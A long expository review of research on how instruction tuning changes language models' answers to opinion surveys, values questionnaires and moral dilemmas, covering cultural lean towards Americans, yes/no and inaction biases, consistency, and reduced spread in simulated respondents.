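Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared nine 7-billion-parameter checkpoints from different stages of training: the base models Llama 2 and Mistral, and seven tuned models that Meta and others had made from them. Most GlobalOpinionQA questions were asked in only a few countries, so they chose one well-covered country from each of seven regions and kept the 245 questions that people in all seven had answered. They used the default prompt from Durmus and colleagues, which stops partway through the assistant's reply, just before the letter of the chosen option. For each checkpoint, they calculated how similar its answer distributions were to each country's, then compared the USA's score with the others.

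The table shows the US advantage in points out of 100. This is the model's similarity to Americans minus its similarity to people in the other country.

| Other country | Llama 2 (base) | Llama 2 Chat (tuned) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 | +4.2 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 | +1.7 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 | +6.0 |

The USA's advantage over Germany and Australia did not change significantly. The shift is therefore towards a group of countries that includes the USA, and these results don't show a shift towards American opinion in particular. The other tuned models followed similar trends. Both base models matched Nigerians better than Americans, while all the tuned models matched Americans better.

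This result did not require American raters. Meta used human ratings for Llama 2 Chat, but the preferences for the other three preference-tuned models, Tülu 2 DPO, Zephyr and Starling, came from GPT-4. GPT-4 is itself a tuned American model, so it may have passed on its own leanings.

### Does a larger US advantage mean more American answers?

The US advantage is a difference between two scores, so it can grow while both scores fall, as the lead of liberals over conservatives did in the Pew comparison. For example, one of the 245 questions asks whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, not a moral issue, or dependent on the situation. The most common American answer, at 47%, was that it is not a moral issue, while 86% of Jordanians called it unacceptable. The next table scores three imaginary models on this question, using 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance.

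| Imaginary model | Similarity to USA | Similarity to Jordan | US advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its answers evenly | 0.69 | 0.45 | 24 |
| Always answers "not a moral issue" | 0.42 | 0.14 | 28 |
| Answers exactly as Americans do | 1.00 | 0.38 | 62 |

If tuning turned the first model into the second, the US advantage would grow, but the model would be much less similar to Americans than before. (Ryan and colleagues name the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of this distance. Using it would change the exact figures but not the pattern.) So their results support the claim that the gap between models' similarity to Americans and their similarity to Jordanians, Chinese people and Nigerians is larger after tuning, but don't establish that tuned models match Americans better than base models do.

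The first row also shows that evenly spread answers are closer to those of the country with the more divided public. The base models' answers were slightly closer to Nigerians', which could mean that the models had learned something about Nigerian opinion, or only that Nigerians' answers to these questions are more evenly spread.

### Why Durmus and Ryan can both be right

Ryan and colleagues found that tuning changed which countries' answers a model matched, while Durmus and colleagues found no strong effect from the amount of RLHF. These findings are compatible because Ryan and colleagues compared untuned models with models that had been through one or more stages of tuning, whereas Durmus and colleagues varied the length of one stage. If most of the shift happens when a model first learns to answer as an assistant, further RLHF would add little.

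The models and questions were different too. Anthropic's model had its own training data and principles partly aimed at reducing a focus on the US. Its country scores came from the full dataset, in which people in different countries answered different questions. The footnote's phrase "strong effect" also matters, because researchers looking at a map of the whole world might not have applied it to a shift of two or three points. Without their figures, we can't tell whether they saw a small shift or none.

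### How large is a shift of 2 to 6 points?

The average shift is modest. A model that answered the alcohol question exactly as Americans do would match the USA better than Nigeria by 62 points, although few questions divide the two countries so sharply. A change of 6 points reversed the order of the two countries only because Llama 2 had matched them almost equally well.

Later work on tuned models shows how much scores can differ between countries. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, had eight tuned models write out a percentage for each answer option in 144 World Values Survey questions, then compared the results with the answers of people in 66 countries. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had a group match score of 0.897 with the USA and 0.786 with Egypt, a gap of 11 points. Ryan and colleagues used a different measure, so the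 comparison is rough, but it suggests that a shift of 2 to 6 points is a noticeable part of the gap between well-matched and poorly matched countries.

A high US score in that study does not necessarily mean that a model leans American. The average answers of all the countries together matched the USA's about as well as DeepSeek-R1's did, so a model that gave the world's average answers would also look close to Americans. DeepSeek-R1's lean shows more clearly in its scores for Egypt, Libya and Myanmar, which it matched less well than the worldwide average did.

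Averages over hundreds of questions also hide the ones where the difference matters most. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) covers only questions on which Indians and Americans differ. One is whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 30% of respondents said "very good" and 17% "very bad", while 63% of Americans said "very bad". The tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B gave "very bad" a probability of 99%, which is closer to the American answers than the Indian ones but far more one-sided than American opinion.

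### A reward model's favourite countries

Ryan and colleagues also looked for a source of the lean in the reward model used to tune Starling. A reward model is a separate model that scores responses during RLHF. From the Reddit forum AskReddit, they collected 554 questions that could be answered with a country's name, such as which country has the best flag or the worst food. They had ChatGPT write an answer to each question with a blank for the name, and checked these answers by hand. Then they filled the blank with each of 181 countries and had the reward model score the results. They ranked the countries on each question, reversed the ranking for questions about something bad, and averaged each country's ranks.

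The USA ranked second of the 181 countries, behind Morocco, and many countries in the Middle East and central Africa ranked low. Ryan and colleagues then compared the reward model's ranking with US adults' ratings of the countries included in polls by Gallup, a polling company. The correlation was 0.926 with the 2017 poll and 0.849 with the 2023 poll, where 1 would mean an identical order. The reward model had therefore learned a ranking much like the American public's, although it was trained on GPT-4's preferences instead of people's.

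Starling, the language model tuned with this reward model, did not adopt its ranking of countries. Ryan and colleagues measured the probability that Starling and its base model, Mistral, gave the same sentences with each country's name. Starling's ranking was close to Mistral's and had little in common with the reward model's. Their explanation is that a reward model affects only responses to the kinds of prompt that come up during tuning, which probably did not include questions about the best or worst country.

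This seems plausible, but the two rankings measure slightly different things. The probability of a sentence depends partly on how common a country's name is in text, so a base model and its tuned version could produce similar rankings even if tuning had changed what the model writes about countries. The test also measures opinions about countries rather than agreement with the people who live there. A model can rate Jordan poorly as a place to visit and still give the same answers as Jordanians to questions about alcohol, so the result doesn't explain where the shift on the survey questions came from.

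### Models built outside the West

If the shift came from the culture of the companies doing the tuning, tuning by Chinese companies should produce a different shift. Ryan and colleagues tested this with two more matched pairs, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 7B and 01.AI's Yi 6B. Tuning moved Yi away from China, Jordan and Nigeria relative to the USA, and left Qwen roughly where it had been. Yi's result is more surprising because its developers tuned it on a dataset almost entirely in Chinese.

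Most of the studies from 2025 and 2026 polled only tuned models, so they show where models end up and not how they got there. They agree that a model built outside the West does not usually match its own country best:

- **China.** *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that Chinese models' answers were still more like Americans' than like Chinese people's. On the World Values Survey, much of the difference came from a few questions. The models and Americans found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, for example. The study names fine-tuning as a probable cause.
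- **China, Poland and the USA.** Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, gave one model from each country descriptions of people to imitate. No model did best on its home country, and Qwen3 4B's worst results were for Chinese people. It was also much the smallest of the three models, which may account for some of this.
- **India.** Agarwal and colleagues tested six models that developers had trained for Indian users. On 94 questions that divide Indians and Americans, three of them leaned towards American answers and the other three towards neither. The researchers averaged over up to 24 orders of the options, so a preference for one position in the list should not explain the lean.

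The Indian study includes one comparison that is close to a before-and-after test, because Sarvam-M is a version of Mistral 3.1 24B with further training for Indian languages. Agarwal and colleagues measured each model's lean as a share of the largest lean a question allows. Sarvam-M was 22% of the way from neutral to fully American, further than Mistral's own tuned model, so the training for Indian languages had not brought the answers closer to Indian opinion.

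The language of the questions explains part of the poor match with home countries. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that the tuned Qwen2.5 72B's group match score with China rose from 0.827 when they asked in English to 0.844 when they asked in Chinese. Even so, the model matched Germany better in English (0.854) than it matched China in either language. Durmus and colleagues had found no such benefit when they asked Anthropic's model translated questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish.

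The lean also appears when models write advice instead of choosing from set answers. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave personal dilemmas to three leading models, including Claude and GPT-5.4, and compared their advice with World Values Survey data from ten countries. All three gave more individualist advice than the survey data would suggest, with the largest difference for Nigeria. But for Japan, the advice was more traditional than Japanese people's survey answers.

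### Taking a country's side

The matched pairs in *It's the humans, not the data* seem to contradict all this. The researchers used incidents between two countries instead of survey questions. They described, for example, one country shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names, and asked the opposite question as a check.

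In six of seven pairs, tuning moved the model towards the side of its maker's country or region. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved in its favour. The exception was again Yi, which moved slightly against China. Qwen2.5 7B changed by far the most, going from roughly even odds of siding with China to about 18 to 1. The other two Chinese models that moved in China's favour ended up close to neutral. With only seven pairs, a result of six out of seven could still be chance.

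These findings are compatible with the survey results, because a model can favour a country in a dispute without answering questions about values as its people would. Qwen, for example, can favour China in a border incident and still answer questions about divorce or abortion more like an American. But the findings do show that tuning doesn't make every model more Western in every respect. *Whose Norms?* (2026) also found that tuning shifts model families in different directions when a culture's norms conflict with a person's own preference.

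### How precise are these positions?

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested how much a model's apparent culture depends on how researchers ask the questions. They gave 12 tuned models from the US, Europe, China and a Saudi-Chinese project the ten survey questions used to place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The map charts values on two axes, one from survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on it. The other ten all landed in the self-expression half, where Western countries tend to be.

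Their exact positions were much less reliable. A friendlier or more combative prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad added the variation from random sampling to the variation from 30 versions of the prompt, then compared the total with the variation between models. The total was larger in 49 of 117 cases (42%).

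This is a bigger problem for ranking models than for identifying the lean they share. The ratio is high whenever the models' answers are similar, and a common lean would make them similar. The problem is also a reason to be cautious about any single matched pair. Ryan and colleagues used one prompt, so a change of 1.7 points in one model could easily depend on its wording. The similar trends in models from several developers are better evidence than the size of any one change.

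## Do moral judgments and personal values shift too?

Opinion polls mostly cover policies and public issues, but psychologists have other questionnaires for measuring personal values and moral judgment. On a widely used values questionnaire, tuned models tend to give more caring answers than their base models. But this change does not reliably appear in the responses the models are likely to give users. When social norms conflict with personal wishes, tuning has moved some models toward the norms and others toward the wishes. In moral dilemmas, a tuned model's verdict can depend on which way round the question is worded.

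### An early comparison of GPT-3 models

Moral foundations theory explains people's moral judgments by the weight they give to a few basic concerns. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave several models a 30-question test of five of these concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. American liberals rely mostly on the first two, while conservatives give all five similar weight. The researchers asked each question 50 times, kept the model's most common rating, and compared the scores with those of political groups among internet users, American students and South Korean students.

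The model the researchers call DaVinci2 was closest to conservative internet users. DaVinci3, which they believed OpenAI had trained with human feedback, was closest to moderate South Koreans and further than DaVinci2 from people in general. The researchers suggest that the pretraining data may have a slight conservative bias, which reinforcement learning possibly corrected.

The comparison can't show whether instruction tuning shifts moral judgments, because the model names appear to refer to text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which are both tuned, so there is no base model to measure a change from. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two versions. And a model can score as conservative on this test without holding conservative views, just by rating everything about equally important. In the Pew comparison, text-davinci-002's answers were already closer to those of liberals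 than to those of very conservative people. If it is the same model, its political position depended on the questionnaire.

### More caring answers on a values questionnaire

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested four matched pairs with two questionnaires. The first, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, has 40 short descriptions of a person, such as someone who thinks it very important to help the people around them. The respondent rates each description from 1 to 6, and the ratings give scores for ten values. The second questionnaire, with ratings from 1 to 5, measured personality.

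Base models can't reliably write out a rating, so the researchers gave both models in each pair the same plain prompt and recorded the probability each model gave to each numbered option. They did this with the scale in both directions and averaged the results. The table shows how many points tuning added to three scores: benevolence (caring for people close to you), universalism (caring for all people and for nature) and agreeableness (being kind and cooperative).

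| Matched pair | Benevolence | Universalism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.00 | −0.09 | +0.24 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +2.22 | +2.14 | +0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.06 | +0.83 | +0.90 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | +1.05 | +1.06 | +0.34 |

Eleven of the twelve scores rose, and the average change across all twelve was an increase of 0.88 points. One rise was only 0.003 points, and Qwen2.5 7B hardly changed on either value, so the result depends mostly on the other three pairs. Gemma 3 4B's rise of more than two points is very large on a six-point scale.

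These questionnaires make it obvious what they measure, which is one reason for caution. Song and colleagues rewrote every item to hide its theme. For example, an item about a helpful person instead described someone whom friends phone first when they are stranded at an airport. They then calculated how much of the variation in a model's ratings depended on which value an item measured. Tuning raised this share from 42% to 61% on average with the original wording, but the share stayed at about 45% with the rewritten items.

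So tuned models probably recognise that an item is about helping others and give the answer most people would approve of. People do something similar in surveys. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from four pairs and the personality questionnaire showed no consistent pattern. The test also measured how closely the ratings followed the themes, not how caring they were.

### Values in ordinary responses

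Song and colleagues also wanted to know whether the same change appears when a model responds to a user. They used a dataset of 104 real queries, taken from chatbot conversations and advice forums, with five possible responses to each. In earlier work, 681 people had filled in short values and personality questionnaires and rated how close each response was to their own thinking. A response counts as expressing benevolence, for example, if people who score high on benevolence tend to identify with it. The researchers scored the models in three steps:

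1. They gave the model a query and calculated the probability that it would produce each of the five responses word for word.
2. For each value, they averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over the responses that express it, first within each query and then across queries.
3. They put the base and tuned models' scores for the ten values on a common scale and subtracted the base scores from the tuned ones.

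On this measure, the average change in the three caring scores was zero. Seven of the twelve went up and five went down.

Tuning did change all four models' ordinary responses, though, and in similar ways. Song and colleagues compared patterns of change across the ten values using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns are the same, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The changes in ordinary responses had an average similarity of 0.78 between one model pair and another, and the lowest was 0.61. But the average similarity between each pair's changes in ordinary responses and its changes on the questionnaire was −0.10, so the questionnaire did not show how tuning had changed the ordinary responses.

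People's questionnaire scores predict which of these responses they identify with, so it was reasonable to expect some agreement between the two tests in models.

It is less clear that the change shared by all four pairs is a change in values. They all scored the same 520 responses, so if tuning makes a certain length or tone more likely in every model, the values that happen to go with that style will score higher too. This seems plausible because, in the study's main experiments, responses expressing the same value had scores no more alike than responses grouped at random. The responses were also fixed in advance, and a model writing freely might say something different.

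### Cultural norms against personal preferences

*Whose Norms?* gives a reason to doubt the common direction that the values questionnaire suggests. In its scenarios, a local custom conflicts with what a person would rather do, and the model has to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference. At a dinner in India, for example, a guest can wait for the host to begin or start eating while the food is hot.

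Tuning moved Llama 3.1 8B strongly towards allowing the preference and Qwen3 4B slightly in the same direction. It moved DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B towards following the norm, with a larger shift in Mistral. In the scenarios based on Wikipedia, the tuned Llama allowed the preference about a third of the time and the tuned Mistral less than 1% of the time. Mistral kept to the norm even when both people preferred to ignore it.

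Two of the four models didn't move towards personal preference, the more individualist choice, so tuning doesn't always make models more Western and liberal. Yet on survey questions, the answers of Zephyr and Starling, two other tuned models built on Mistral, had moved towards those of Americans relative to those of Nigerians. Tuning can evidently move the same base model in different directions, depending on who tunes it and what the questions are about.

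The study suggests that rewarding respect and appropriateness in training favours the norm, while rewarding helpfulness and the user's freedom to choose favours the preference. Developers who all want a considerate assistant could therefore get opposite results, depending on which kind of consideration their training data rewards. The developers' descriptions of their training partly fit this explanation. Meta says that it tuned Llama with human feedback for helpfulness and safety, while Mistral's description mentions little beyond instruction tuning. But the study acknowledges that these descriptions are too general to establish a cause.

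There is also no single human answer that the models should move towards. In the study, 200 people from five countries answered questions about similar scenarios, and they disagreed most when the scenario was set in their own country. The two-option format excludes compromises, such as asking the host whether it is all right to start.

### "No" and inaction in moral dilemmas

In some moral dilemmas, the wording of the question can determine a model's answer. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the tuned Llama 3.1 with Americans who answered the same questions. The models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did. Most of the models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no".

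404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates both biases with the example of a roommate who needs help while you have an important call. The next table extends the example to four questions.

| Situation | Question | Answering "no" means | Doing nothing means |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are on the call | Do you leave the call to help? | Not helping | Not helping |
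| You are on the call | Do you stay on the call instead of helping? | Helping | Not helping |
| You are with your roommate and the call is about to start | Do you stay and help? | Not helping | Helping |
| You are with your roommate and the call is about to start | Do you go to the call instead of helping? | Helping | Helping |

A model that answers "no" to the first question seems to put the call first. If it also answers "no" to the second, it seems to put the roommate first, although the situation is the same. A model that always answers "no" helps in the second and fourth rows, and one that always does nothing helps in the third and fourth. We can't infer from either pattern how much the roommate matters to the model.

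Even a partial bias can reverse a result. Suppose a model has no preference between the two actions but answers "no" 70% of the time. It would appear to help 30% of the time on the first question and 70% on the second. Only the average, 50%, reflects its lack of preference. A researcher who asked only one question would conclude that the model was selfish or caring, depending on which one they asked.

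404 Media reports that reversing the question in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit produced a gap of 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models. In dilemmas about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. Asking only the second kind of question would therefore make the models seem almost perfectly altruistic.

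### Do these biases come from tuning?

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases came from: the base model, Meta's chatbot, and Centaur, which was instead trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases toward "no" and toward inaction.

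Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from tuning models to be chatbots. The evidence is good but covers only one model family. As with the political orientation tests, the base model may have seemed unbiased only because its answers were close to random. Centaur shows that further training doesn't have to produce these biases.

Other researchers have also found the bias toward "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether five models share people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey question says, and found the opposite. Replacing neutral A/B options with yes/no options in English raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement.

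The pattern has become less uniform since then. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with the questions worded both ways. On a scale from −1 (always "no") to 1 (always "yes"), Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91. Most of this was bias towards the word "no" itself, and the rest was towards the option printed last.

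GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning turned off, seemed almost unbiased, scoring only −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters, the model scored 0.42, a clear lean towards affirming whatever the question proposed. It would tend to say that it approved of an action when asked if it approved, and that it opposed the same action when asked if it opposed it. With yes/no answers, an aversion to the word "yes" probably cancelled this lean.

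Huang did not test base models, so these results can't show which biases come from tuning. But the biases do make it risky to treat a single yes/no answer as a model's moral position. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) reached a similar conclusion about earlier research after finding that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could alter the answers.

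### Which models are more consistent?

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found that base models change their verdicts with the wording less than tuned models do, even though nobody has trained them to answer questions. They had GPT-4 write questions on more than 300 topics, with several related questions per topic and several paraphrases of each question. For euthanasia, one question might ask whether it is morally acceptable and another whether it should be legal. They then measured how far a model's answer distributions differed from one another, using a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence that can compare more than two distributions. A score of 0 means the distributions are identical, and with two options the maximum is about 0.46.

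| Respondent | Average inconsistency within a topic | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

In the other matched pairs, from the Llama and Yi families, the base model was also more consistent than the tuned one, except that the tuned Llama 3 70B was more consistent across paraphrases of the same question.

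Tuned models' consistency also varied more from topic to topic. The tuned Llama 3 70B was perfectly consistent on women's rights but scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, while its base model scored about 0.1 and 0.2 on the same two topics. People's consistency varied by topic too. Some of this variation is reasonable, since a person can think euthanasia is immoral and still want it to be legal.

These results are easy to misread because the measure gives low scores to models whose probabilities stay close to 50%. Suppose a base model supports euthanasia with a probability of 60% on one question and 40% on the next, while a tuned model goes from 95% to 5%. Both models change sides, but the ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two answers, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.03 for the base model and 0.71 for the tuned one.

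The comparison with people has the same flaw. Each person gave a single answer to each question, which Moore and colleagues had to treat as a probability of 100%, so every change of answer counted in full. The models could spread probability across several answers, so their changes could count for less.

The bias toward "no" could also explain some of the tuned models' inconsistency. In the controversial American topics, "yes" meant support in 65% of the questions and opposition in most of the others, so a model that tends to answer "no" would seem to switch sides within a topic. In the uncontroversial topics, "yes" meant support 94% of the time, so the same bias would cause much less inconsistency. The tuned Llama 3 70B was more than twice as consistent on those topics. Moore and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a model's views may simply be firmer on uncontroversial topics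 such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such as euthanasia.

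## Do tuned models lose the spread of human answers?

People within one party or country disagree, so a model can get a group's most common answer right and still misrepresent the group. Its answers can differ from people's in three kinds of spread: how it divides probability among the options of one question, how much its answers vary from one simulated person to the next, and how far apart it places different groups. Tuned models usually show too little of the first two kinds, but they tend to place groups too far apart when imitating them.

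The spread of answers within groups can shrink while the differences between groups grow. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans answer "yes" to a question, and a model plays 50 members of each party. If it answers "yes" for every Democrat and "no" for every Republican, its answers split 50–50 overall, the same as among real people. But it has removed all the disagreement within each party and raised the difference between the parties from 20 points to 100.

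### Near-certain answers

In the Pew comparison, text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and on contentious topics its answers were close to the most common answers of liberals and moderates. For example, its answers gave Joe Biden a 99% approval rating. It matched the full range of Democrats' answers less well than davinci did, although, as Santurkar and colleagues point out, comparing only the most common answers would have made it look highly representative of Democrats.

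Anthropic's tuned model was similarly one-sided, as with its 1.35% for "a strong economy". Naming a country in the prompt could change which answer it favored, but did not restore the disagreement found among people. When Durmus and colleagues asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave "morally unacceptable" 0.8% by default, while about 31% of both Americans and Russians chose that answer. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, the figure rose to 73.9%, and "morally acceptable" got only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose it.

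Neither of these studies could cleanly compare its most one-sided model with a matching base version. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) compared several pairs of base and tuned models on GlobalOpinionQA, averaging over five prompts. Tuning increased the Jensen-Shannon distance from Americans' answers from 0.43 to 0.56 for Llama 2 7B, from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. The distances from Japanese and German answers also rose, and the answers' entropy fell. A model can keep this distance fairly low just by spreading its answers evenly, so the figures are better evidence that tuning reduces spread than that it removes knowledge of people's opinions. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found a related problem with calibration. In all ten comparisons, the probabilities from tuned Gemma and Qwen models matched actual frequencies less closely than those from their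 base versions.

A lopsided distribution would matter less if researchers could recover the missing answers by asking many times. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested repeated sampling by telling models how often to give each answer, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and then calling them 200 times. GPT-4o, a tuned OpenAI model, answered A every time. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so the instruction affected which answer it gave, but it did not reproduce the proportions.

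They also ran the test on three matched pairs of base and tuned models, using five sets of proportions. Tuning raised the average total variation between the requested and actual shares from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The base models were not reliable either, and all three did badly when five options had unequal shares.

The usual remedy for repetitive output is to raise the temperature, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities before it picks a token by dividing the logarithm of the odds between any two options. For some of the requested distributions, GPT-4o favored its top option over the second by more than a million to one, a log odds of over 14. A 70/30 split has a log odds of 0.85, so producing one would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

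### Do simulated people differ enough?

Researchers who simulate a survey usually give the model a persona, a short description of a person to imitate, and ask each question once per persona. They treat the reply as a random draw from the answers such people give. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) explains that survey researchers think a person's answer depends partly on which considerations come to mind at that moment, so the same person may answer differently another day. GPT-4o's answers varied much less. When Jang and colleagues gave it five personas and asked each one 20 Pew questions 50 times, it gave the same answer every time for 57% of the 100 persona-question pairs.

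A model can still give different answers for different personas, and *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measured how much these answers vary. The study used 10,000 respondent-question pairs from the World Values Survey, covering 12 countries. Each persona described the respondent's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and general values in about 60 words. Ziaei recorded the model's most likely answer for each pair, then divided the standard deviation of these answers by that of the real answers for each question in each country. The resulting spread ratio is 1 if the model's answers vary as much as people's.

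The table follows Llama 3.1 70B through the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 tuning. The five Western countries are Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. The other seven are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

| Checkpoint | Spread ratio, all countries | Five Western countries | Seven other countries | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
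| Base | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After SFT | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 51.2% |
| After DPO | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 49.7% |
| Final | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 50.6% |

SFT halved the spread and raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, and the later stages changed little. Even that small gain isn't impressive, because always giving each question's most common answer would have been right 52.6% of the time. (In the sampling test by Jang and colleagues, by contrast, OLMo 2's errors grew at every stage of tuning.)

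The base model's answers varied 22% more than people's, so some of the spread lost in tuning was excess. But the final model's answers varied 40% less than people's. The base model's answers were also closer to the real ones in each country, with an average 1-Wasserstein distance of 0.52 points on the answer scale, compared with 0.69 to 0.71 for the tuned checkpoints. The prompts may account for part of the change, because the base model completed a plain profile and question, while the tuned models got a chat instruction to answer exactly as the person would.

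A ratio of 1 is also probably not the right target. People who fit the same persona give different answers, and a model that gives one best guess per persona can't reproduce those differences. Ziaei estimated from the variation among real respondents with matching personas that a perfect forecaster limited to one best guess would have a ratio of about 0.31. By that standard, the tuned checkpoints are not too narrow overall, and the base model's answers depend on the persona far more than real answers do. The fall from 1.22 to 0.59 is a large change in behaviour, but it doesn't measure how much human disagreement the model would reproduce if its answers were random draws.

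Studies that did use random draws also found that tuned models' answers vary less than people's. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) sampled 200 answers to each of many short scenarios about subjects such as fair wages and discrimination. Tuned models' answers had a lower standard deviation than people's. Base models' answers varied more, but far more of them were invalid, and the paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from them.

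Ziaei's averages also come from just six questions, which gave very different results. GPT-4o had an overall ratio of 0.58, but its ratios on the separate questions ranged from 0 to 1.09:

| Question | GPT-4o's spread ratio |
|---|---|
| How important is family in your life? | 0.03 |
| Do men make better political leaders than women? | 1.00 |
| How much confidence do you have in religious institutions? | 1.09 |
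| How much confidence do you have in the government? | 0.49 |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 0.82 |
| Is it justifiable for a man to beat his wife? | 0.00 |

Nearly everyone calls family very important, so a model that always gives this answer loses little of the spread. But on the last question, which uses a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10, Kenyans' average answer was 3.44, with a standard deviation of almost 3, while GPT-4o answered 1 for every respondent in every country. This is a poor simulation of Kenyan opinion, although few people would want an assistant to answer otherwise.

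The difference between Western and other countries seems more robust than the exact ratios. The gap was absent in the base model and appeared after SFT. The 95% intervals are wide (0.63 to 1.01 for the Western countries and 0.31 to 0.56 for the others), but they don't overlap. Every other tuned model in the study had a gap of at least 0.20, except Qwen 3.5 9B, which had almost none. Tuning therefore doesn't always narrow non-Western answers more than Western ones, and the effect may depend on the base model.

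The study's most striking figure, a ratio of 0.11 for Nigeria, comes from a Tülu model that Ziaei trained further, with DPO, on answers to other World Values Survey questions, so it does not measure the effect of ordinary instruction tuning. Ziaei also ran the temperature test on this model, not on the standard Tülu checkpoints. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed 3.7% of the model's answers and moved its overall ratio from 0.50 to 0.51.

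### Can survey data restore the spread?

Training a model on survey answers does not have to reduce the spread of its answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small tuned models on answers from three surveys. They measured spread by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, which is the sum of the squared shares of each answer. This probability is 0.50 for a 50/50 split and 0.82 for a 90/10 split, so if a model split 90/10 where people split 50/50, two of its answers would match 1.64 times as often as two people's answers.

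Before the training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough survey data, all four came close to 1. The researchers also proved that a model's probability of repetition can't differ from people's by more than the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their answer distributions. So if a model has learned the human distribution almost exactly, its answers can't be much too narrow or much too spread out.

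*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found a similar improvement on 22 questions. Training on survey data raised the average variance of the simulated answers from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the human variance of 0.10. Despite this, the distributions of answers still differed detectably from the human ones on almost every question.

The training method probably explains much of the contrast with Ziaei. Skobelev and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. The models in Ziaei's temperature test had gone through DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Ziaei's results fit this explanation, since SFT on survey answers reduced Qwen's ratio by 0.05 and DPO reduced it by 0.11.

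### Differences between groups

A model can show too little disagreement within each group and still make the groups very different from each other. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested this using written answers from their three matched pairs of models to 59 Pew questions on economic issues. Each model answered as six kinds of American: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, people with high incomes and Protestants. For each of the 15 possible pairs of groups, the researchers measured the total variation between the two groups' answers, once for real people and once for the model.

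| Model | Size of group differences relative to people's: base | Tuned | Correlation with people's group differences: base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 69% | 224% | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 66% | 201% | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 70% | 206% | 0.61 | 0.59 |

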